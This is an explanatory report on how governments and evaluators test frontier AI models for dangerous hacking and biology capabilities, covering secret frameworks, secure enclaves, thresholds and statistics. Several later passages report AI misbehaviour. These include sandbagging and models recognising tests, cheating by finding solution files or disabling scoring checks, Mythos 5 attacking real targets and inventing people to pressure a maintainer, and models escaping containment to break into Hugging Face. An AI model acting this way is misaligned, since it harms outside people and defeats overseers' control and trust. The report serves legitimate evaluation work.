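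The hacking benchmark is worth hiding because attackers could use it to choose or improve their tools, but that reason does not apply to rules about logs, staff access or the protection of trade secrets. On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for a public framework. They also asked for an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary, to their questions about who would judge the models, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. The same division would work for the framework, with the terms in a public document and the benchmark in a secret annex.

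Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework's text from four agencies on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The White House science office then produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

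For now, a developer considering the scheme should ask officials for the full text under a non-disclosure agreement before handing over a model. Outsiders should not assume that a review under the framework met any particular standard, because the public cannot check what the standard was.

### The terms private evaluators get

Private evaluators have less bargaining power than governments, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can choose another. They usually sign non-disclosure agreements, often have only days or a few weeks with a model, and may have to show the developer a draft of their report. METR's report on GPT-5, for example, says that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication.

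An approval clause lets the company block the whole report, which goes further than letting it remove trade secrets. Even if the company never does so, an evaluator may soften a finding to avoid a dispute. Evaluators should always disclose the clause, as METR did, so that readers can at least discount the report accordingly.

Outside evaluators also rarely receive a model's weights. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that only evaluators with close ties to a developer, such as its employees, tend to get them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has been given a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its test questions secret. Evaluators therefore usually send their questions through the developer's interface, where the company can read them. Contracts often forbid the developer to record the questions, but it could still do so by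 accident. The paper cites research that found evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

Government testers have the same problem when they test a model on the company's computers. Unlike most private evaluators, they can solve it by bringing the model into their own classified facility. For evaluators without that option, the most promising solution is technical.

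### How a secure enclave hides both the model and the questions

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip. While a program runs, the chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory and can issue a signed fingerprint of the running software. Before sending any data, a remote user can compare that fingerprint with the expected one, which will not match if somebody has altered the software.

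Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use an enclave with PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator prepares its questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
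3. Each side obtains the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, each side supplies a fake version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
5. Both sides upload their real material in encrypted form. Either may hide parts of its code from the other.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The software restricts any hidden part to a list of approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
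7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

A secure enclave lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and five entries from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest went on writing, reviewing and approving the code. The pilot showed that two organisations could follow the steps, but neither had to trust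 the enclave with anything valuable.

The first test with real secrets came in 2026, when Google DeepMind put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the method particularly important for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies.

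This was a real advance, but the evaluators still had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and would have taken too much engineering work to remove, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or confine it to approved operations. The enclave also ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them, but here the cloud company was also the developer from which the evaluators wanted to hide their questions. An independent cloud company would be a better host, if the developer could accept it.

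Scale is another limit. The pilot used a small model on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many linked machines, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. Hacking tests are also harder to run in an enclave than a list of questions, because the model needs a practice network and testers often want to watch what it does and change their approach. For the next year or two, enclaves seem most useful for secret question sets in biology, chemistry and nuclear science, where a leak would do the most harm. NIST is also collaborating with OpenMined on such evaluations, so government testers may adopt the method.

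A secure enclave does not make up for weaknesses in the agreement's other terms. If the developer uploads a model that refuses every request, the evaluator will learn only about refusals. The agreement still has to specify which version will be tested, and it should require a fingerprint of the weights so that the evaluator can later check whether the same model went on sale.

### What remains of 30 days

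Work other than testing takes up much of a 30-day window. The hypothetical calendar below uses durations chosen to be plausible for a small team testing for hacking and biological risks.

| Days | Work | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Set up secure access, connect the tools, check that the model works | 5 days |
| 6–17 | Main tests | 12 days |
| 18–21 | Rerun failed tests and check surprising results | 4 days |
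| 22–25 | Analyse the results and write the report | 4 days |
| 26–28 | The developer reads the draft and replies | 3 days |
| 29–30 | Correct the report and brief officials | 2 days |

The testers have 12 days for their main tests, or 16 including reruns. If day 1 is a Monday and the staff work only on weekdays, the 12 days contain eight working days, although automated tests can run over the weekend. A late change to the model would disrupt the testing most. If the developer sends an improved version on day 18, the testers must either repeat 12 days of work in four days or report on a version that nobody will use.

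Set-up, writing the report, the developer's reply and the final corrections take 14 days in this example, however long the window is. The 14-day limit that some in industry wanted would therefore leave no time for testing unless the team cut or overlapped these steps. The 90 days in the May draft would leave 76 days for testing, enough to repeat everything on a second version of the model. Thirty days is workable for a team that has its tests ready, but too short for a team that has to design new tests.

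The easiest way to gain time is to prepare before the window opens. Testers can connect their tools to the developer's previous model, arrange clearances and settle the contract weeks in advance. In the example, this would free all five set-up days and raise the time for tests and reruns from 16 days to 21. Early preparation matters even more for enclaves, because Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computing does. The developer can also agree to limit its reply to factual errors and trade secrets, which should take three days. Reopening the conclusions could take up the rest of the month.

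## Setting danger thresholds and judging whether a result meets them

Before testing a model, testers should decide which results would count as dangerous. If a model breaks into a practice network in 22% of attempts, one official may find that alarming while another points out that it failed 78% of the time. Once they know the score, both will be tempted to set the threshold to suit their view of the release.

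### From a worry to a test

Testers need a threat scenario before they can test a reasonable worry such as "AI could help criminals attack hospitals". The scenario describes who the attackers are, what they want and what they can already do. Testers then look for the step where those attackers usually get stuck, because a model that helps with any other step changes little.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a gang of five people with ordinary technical skills wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The gang can already buy stolen passwords and get into a clerk's computer, but it usually fails to get from there to the administrator account that controls the whole network. A model that writes more convincing scam emails would hardly help, because the gang already gets in without it, but a model that could find a way from the clerk's computer to the administrator account might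 enable the gang to shut the hospital down.

Testers could represent this step with a task on a practice network of 30 computers. The model starts with the clerk's account and succeeds if it creates a file that only the administrator can create, which a program can check. The task leaves out a lot, including the hospital's security staff and backups, and the testers should record these omissions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Britain and the United States, advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they exclude.

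The testers also need a baseline, which measures how well people do without the model. They might have 20 people with the gang's level of skill attack the same network for two days using ordinary hacking tools. If two succeed, the baseline is 10%. A second baseline, measured with the best model anyone can already download, would show how much the new model adds to what the gang could use today.

A human baseline can change how a score should be interpreted. UK AISI reports that experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. A model that scores 42% in biology has therefore done better than the experts, even though 42% would be a failing grade on most school exams. But these questions test knowledge, and a model that knows the answers may still be poor at guiding someone through laboratory work.

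### Writing the threshold down

In the hospital example, the threshold might be that the model takes over the network in at least 30% of attempts, with up to $1,000 of computing per attempt. The threshold should include the spending limit because the same model may reach 30% at $1,000 but not at $50. The 30% figure is three times the human baseline, but choosing it is a judgement about how much extra danger would justify a delay, so the officials who will have to act on the result should help choose it. A lower figure would catch more of the dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones.

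Developers also set their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy METR studied for its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help develop biological weapons. Someone still has to turn a phrase like that into a task and a score. Borrowing a developer's threshold saves a government tester time and makes the developer more likely to accept the result, but it also lets the developer decide what counts as dangerous.

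Fixing the threshold in advance is part of preregistration, which researchers in many fields use to stop themselves from changing the question after seeing the results. As the International Network describes it, evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. The draft has blanks where the numbers will go, so the team has to agree in advance on what each possible number would mean.

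Confidential testers can do this too. They can leave a dated copy with an inspector general, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. If they release the document years later, anybody can check that it is the original. They should add a long random string to the document before computing the fingerprint, since an outsider could otherwise try every likely threshold until the fingerprint matched.

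### Public and classified benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. When a benchmark is public, other researchers can repeat the test and use it to compare models. One of its many users will probably also notice mistakes, such as a wrong answer key or a scoring program that counts some successes as failures.

Public questions end up in training data, which can distort scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model can answer 40% of them without having seen them before. If 30 questions have leaked into its training data with their answers and it has memorised them, it will get those 30 right plus 40% of the other 70, for a score of 58%. In danger tests, a leak can also lower the score if the model has learned to refuse the known questions. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce score inflation, and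 this also helps with the refusal problem.

Classified benchmarks can also include software flaws that only the government knows about, or the methods of a particular foreign hacking group. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But errors in the answer key could go unnoticed for years, because the few people allowed to see it may all have helped write it.

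A tester can keep a benchmark secret and still give outsiders some way to check it. For example, the owner of a classified benchmark could run it on ten older public models and publish only their ranking. If a model widely known to be weak ranked first, outsiders would have reason to suspect a fault, without learning any of the questions. A second team with clearances could also rescore a sample of the results by hand.

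NIST has begun to use another arrangement, in which the test data are hidden but not necessarily classified. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program lets developers and researchers test models on data they have never seen, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. The program starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, not with dangerous capabilities, but most hacking and biology tests could work the same way. They would need classified questions only where a realistic test depends on real secrets.

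In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to combine the public and classified approaches. Budd praised the NSA's expertise but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside it and to publish as much of its research as possible. He cited CAISI's findings of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI had warned businesses against unsafe products by publishing those findings, which it could not have done if they were classified.

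### Section 3(a) and the NSA's two roles

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, applies the classified approach to hacking. It has the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, but does not need their agreement.

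The phrase "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. In the Federation of American Scientists proposal for outside assessors, Mingyan Liu takes it to mean both, and her objection that nobody outside could catch a mistake depends on that reading.

A threshold set too low would require review of models that pose little risk, while one set too high would let a dangerous model through without review, and the public would learn of it only after an attack. The NSA has an interest in a low threshold, because it would get early access to more models. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That is understandable given the agency's mission, but it is a reason to have someone else review the threshold.

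The best argument against an outside check is that nobody in the federal government except the NSA could do the work, but this is weak because checking a benchmark takes far fewer people than building and running one. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that only the NSA has both the technical skill and the staff to red-team the leading models.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders cannot tell whether those models crossed the threshold or officials acted for other reasons, because the benchmark and the results are secret.

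Developers may also know little about the threshold or how their models scored. Under section 3(a), officials share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the same condition applies to the threshold. Hickok notes that staff without security clearances may never learn how their own company's model scored. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can assess a model even if its developer stays out of the voluntary framework. In practice, the agency can test any model that is on sale or available for download, but it needs the developer's cooperation, or some other legal power, to examine an unreleased model.

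#### What officials could publish

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should be secret but argues that officials could publish which abilities trigger review, what standard of evidence applies and how the director reaches a decision. She compares this to export controls, under which the government has long published limits such as encryption key lengths while classifying its methods of assessment. She also wants developers to receive written reasons and a way to appeal to another authority.

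A public threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could serve as a first screen for deciding which models officials test. Past American proposals used 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A developer can work out its total before training starts, but nobody knows how well a model hacks until it is tested. However, De Mooy warns that compute is a poor measure of danger. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American figure, and then make the model much better at hacking with a small amount of extra training.

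Section 3(a) covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. Thresholds for biological, chemical and nuclear risks have to come mainly from CAISI's agreements with developers and the developers' own policies.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the model in the hospital example fails all of its first 20 attempts. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. A model that succeeds 14% of the time fails 86% of the time, so its chance of failing 20 times in a row is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians call 14% the one-sided 95% upper bound, because a model with any higher success rate would have succeeded at least once in 20 attempts more than 95% of the time.

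When no attempts succeed, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound, which is 1% for 300 attempts. The table shows the exact bounds, rounded, and the chance that a model with a true success rate of 1% would have no successes.

| Attempts, all failures | Success rate could still be up to | Chance that a 1% model shows no success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
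| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, a tester who stops after 20 attempts will see no successes about four times out of five. An attacker who makes 500 attempts with the same model has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Whether a 1% success rate is dangerous depends on how many times an attacker can try and whether they can recognize a success. Someone searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can try 500 times without anyone noticing, and can easily tell which attempt worked. Someone attacking a live hospital network may set off an alarm on the third try. In biology, each attempt may take weeks, and a novice given 500 different sets of instructions may be unable to tell which one is right. The threshold should therefore state how many attempts a realistic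 attacker would get.

The same arithmetic applies to results near the threshold, which is 30% in the hospital example. If the model succeeds in 4 of 20 attempts, its score of 20% is apparently well below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. If it succeeds in 40 of 200 attempts, the score is the same but the interval narrows to roughly 15% to 26%, and the tester can say with some confidence that the model is below the threshold. A cautious rule is to declare a model below the threshold only when the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the tester should run more attempts or, if there is no time for that, the result should lead to the same precautions as one above the threshold.

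These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the success rate is constant. A team that makes 300 attempts on one practice network learns a lot about that network but little about others, which may have different weaknesses. If the team instead makes 20 attempts on each of 15 networks, it still should not treat the results as 300 independent pieces of evidence about hacking in general. In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that can separate differences between questions from luck on a single attempt. NIST tested this approach on results from 22 frontier models and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

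Large numbers of attempts are expensive. One set of tests on one model, with 300 attempts at each of 20 tasks, would cost $600,000 at $100 per attempt. That is 6% of the American center's annual budget. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop, which it says keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Testers who use such a tool should set the stopping rule before testing, for the same reason that they set the threshold beforehand.

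### Why a low score may mislead

Running more attempts reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a fault that affects every attempt. If a model refuses a request 300 times, the tester learns no more about its ability than from a single refusal.

#### Weak elicitation

The tester may have failed to bring out what the model can do. Elicitation includes the wording of the request, the tools and computing power the model can use, and the number of retries. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 records of its own tests and found refusals and faults in the use of tools (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*). Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, refuses in 30, and fails in another 10 because its tools broke. Its success rate is 10% overall, but 17% across the 60 attempts in which it tried with working tools. An attacker who can get past the refusals would have a success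 rate closer to 17%.

The amount of computing allowed in a test often has a larger effect. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests of models on hacking tasks at different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI measured the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the limit went from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. If the danger threshold had been a two-hour task, the model would have crossed it only at the higher limit.

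UK AISI now tests models at several computing limits. If a model's score is still rising at the highest limit, UK AISI treats that score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Extra computing does not always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to test it.

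Testers can also tune their prompts too closely to particular questions, so that the score overstates how well the model would do on new ones. The International Network recommends splitting a benchmark into a few questions for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final test. With a benchmark of 100 questions, that may leave only 24 for the final test. If the model fails all 24, its true success rate could still be up to about 12%. The Network treats the percentages as a starting point, and a team testing for rare abilities should write more questions or reserve a larger share for the final test.

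#### A model that recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may act more cautiously than it would with a real user, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Its test results would then be weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed environment on the institute's own research system. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and part of the institute's research history. The institute had set out to see what an agent could learn, so the experiment does not show that models routinely investigate their testers, but a capable model can evidently find clues its testers overlooked.

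Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". The International Network advises them to report any they find, but warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. A better check is to run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as many as possible removed. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the signs affect the model. If there is no gap, either the signs do not affect the model or it recognised the test both times, and the tester often cannot tell which.

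#### A different version after release

The model on sale can be more capable than the tested version because of further training, new tools from the developer, or more effective ways of using it that customers find. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks even while improving on average, so a tester cannot just add a few points to an old score. The safest course is to rerun the tasks that came closest to the threshold.

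The tested version can also be less capable than the developer intended. Companies sometimes round off a model's weights to save memory, which can reduce its capability, and a fault in the software that runs the model can do the same without producing an error message. The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's own scores. If the developer reports 70% on a public benchmark and the tester gets 50%, the tester should find out why before starting the dangerous tasks.

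#### Tasks unlike real attacks

A practice network may be harder than a real one, for example if it has a single hidden route to the administrator's account where a real hospital has a dozen. A model's low score would then understate the danger. A score can also overstate the danger, because most practice networks have no security staff watching for intruders, and a model that succeeds on one might be caught within minutes in a real hospital. Testers can estimate both effects by having professional hackers attempt the practice network and compare it with real ones they have worked on.

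Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. UK AISI gave models internet access during hacking tests because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs the models used this access to act against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened its access controls before resuming most of its work around 1 October. The tighter controls protect outsiders, but a model without internet access lacks some of an attacker's tools, so a low score is now slightly less reassuring than it was before.

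High scores need checking as well. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model may look up the answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment or switch off the check that would have recorded a failure. Some cheating is also evidence of ability, since a model that breaks into the scoring system to change its mark has shown some skill at hacking. Testers should read the records of surprising successes as carefully as those of failures.

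#### What the current guidance leaves out

Official guidance is most developed for tests that a computer can score automatically. CAISI published a draft guide to these tests in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results. The International Network's guide, which builds on that draft, excludes the interpretation of results, studies of how much a model helps people, and most of the special problems of testing models that act on their own. These are the topics on which a tester most needs guidance when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A new testing team that follows the guidance closely must still decide where to set the threshold and how sure to be that a model is below it.

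## Testing for hacking ability

Of the abilities that worry governments, hacking is the easiest to score automatically, because a program can usually check whether a break-in succeeded. Hacking tests are also unusually likely to harm people outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had attacked real people or companies during testing.

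### From puzzles to company networks

The simplest tests are puzzles known as capture-the-flag challenges. The model has to find a weakness in a small target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. UK AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Puzzles are easy to repeat, so they suit comparisons between models, but each one tests a narrow skill. Every puzzle also has a solution, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a system that has no usable flaw.

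Tests on real software come closer to what attackers do, and they involve two separate skills, finding a flaw and exploiting it. A model might find that a program never checks the length of what a user types, then exploit this by building an input that gives it control of the computer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, describes about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. One of them, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit 898 known flaws when given a description of each. It switches off the standard protections that would hinder these attacks on an ordinary computer. ExploitBench leaves those protections on but covers only 41 flaws, all in one browser component.

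Finding flaws is harder to test. If testers use old flaws, they have an answer key, but the model's training data may have described those flaws. If they use current software, they cannot tell how many flaws the model missed, because nobody knows how many the software contains.

The most realistic tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated company network on which the model must complete a long series of steps. On a UK AISI range called The Last Ones, a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

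Even ranges leave out much of what makes real attacks fail. UK AISI acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. The scores therefore don't measure stealth. The ranges also lack time pressure, because the test limits how much computing the model can use but nobody repairs a flaw or changes a password while it works.

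### UK AISI's results in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. UK AISI published its first results the same month. On expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. Its performance was still improving at that limit, so the result is a minimum estimate. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

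OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete a range. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and Shah (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The table shows them alongside the earlier results and those for Zero Energy, a harder range.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None in 10 (16 of 32 steps on average) |
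| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The difference between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is more able than the older one. If the two versions were equally able and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The newer version also did better on Cooling Tower, though, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

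According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave the stronger version to its selected partners on 7 April. The British results published that month therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use.

UK AISI built the Zero Energy range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through the network, which removes the usual hint that a solution exists. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking disabled, solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs instead of 12 because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest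 cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply that the model's true success rate on this network is above about 78%, by the same kind of calculation as for a run of failures. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so cost would hardly deter an attacker who had the model without its safeguards. But *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a reasonably well-protected network that nobody is guarding, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a bank with staff on duty at night. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest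 cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Models quickly become too capable for these ranges to be useful tests. Less than eight months passed between the first completion of The Last Ones and complete success on a much harder network. UK AISI's forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Once every new model completes a range, testers can no longer use it to rank models or measure how far past a threshold they are, so they need to be building the next range before models complete the current one.

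The results also give defenders some warning about models that anyone can download. In 2026 UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, organisations may have only about half a year after the release of a closed model like GPT-6.2 Astra before attackers can run a model with similar hacking ability and no safeguards.

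### What outsiders could check

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research group that UK AISI has funded for other work, could test this claim because the institute and others had published their scores. Epoch combined the benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval was 3 to 13 months, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but even the low end is ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

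The sceptics' comparison was flawed because some of the tests used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic was offering partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and a large search with an older model might also have found many of them. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

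The most informative case was curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. A single project with unusually clean code is not conclusive, but it is a useful test because earlier searches had already found the easy flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. This still helps maintainers who have to read every report.

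Because UK AISI published its results, Epoch AI, an outside group, was able to correct a public misunderstanding within about two months, but it could not check everything. It had to read many of the scores off graphs, and it left the Cooling Tower result out of its index because UK AISI had published the number of completions but not the average number of steps. Outsiders without access to Mythos Preview also could not repeat the tests.

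Differences in scoring rules cause further problems. UK AISI averages single attempts, while OpenAI counts one of its own ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would average 10% under the first rule but have about an 81% chance of passing under the second. Testers could prevent most of these problems by publishing a table of the model version, number of attempts, computing limit, scoring rule and average progress, which would give attackers almost no useful information.

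Much less is known about US government results. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The assessment ranks the American models as a group and includes no separate US findings on Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the NSA's assessments are classified and CAISI no longer publishes its research, outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments agree about these models, or whether a large disagreement has revealed a flaw in either government's tests.

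### Tests that attacked real targets

In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs on seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed internet access, as it normally did, so that the models could download tools. In 10 of the runs, models acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

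The model was trying to finish the exercise. In some runs, it concluded from a mistake in the instructions that no solution existed within the rules, which may have pushed it towards more extreme methods. But it also went beyond the exercise's limits in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, because testers had assumed that a model trained to behave well would do so without being told.

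The activity began on Saturday 25 July, but the institute's security staff did not notice it until the morning of Tuesday 28 July, when they saw data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Detection took three days because the institute had only general security monitoring and none designed for the test itself.

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned behaviour in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), the company found severe overreach and dishonesty. At UK AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in a simulation. Their *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that the model often decided its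 targets were simulated, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the two investigations differ on whether this was due to improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Testers should not relax their containment until that is settled.

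#### The OpenAI and Anthropic breaches

The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that July also happened during hacking tests. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, mainly a research model it never intended to release. The models had no direct internet access, but they got out through an internal service for installing software and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident.

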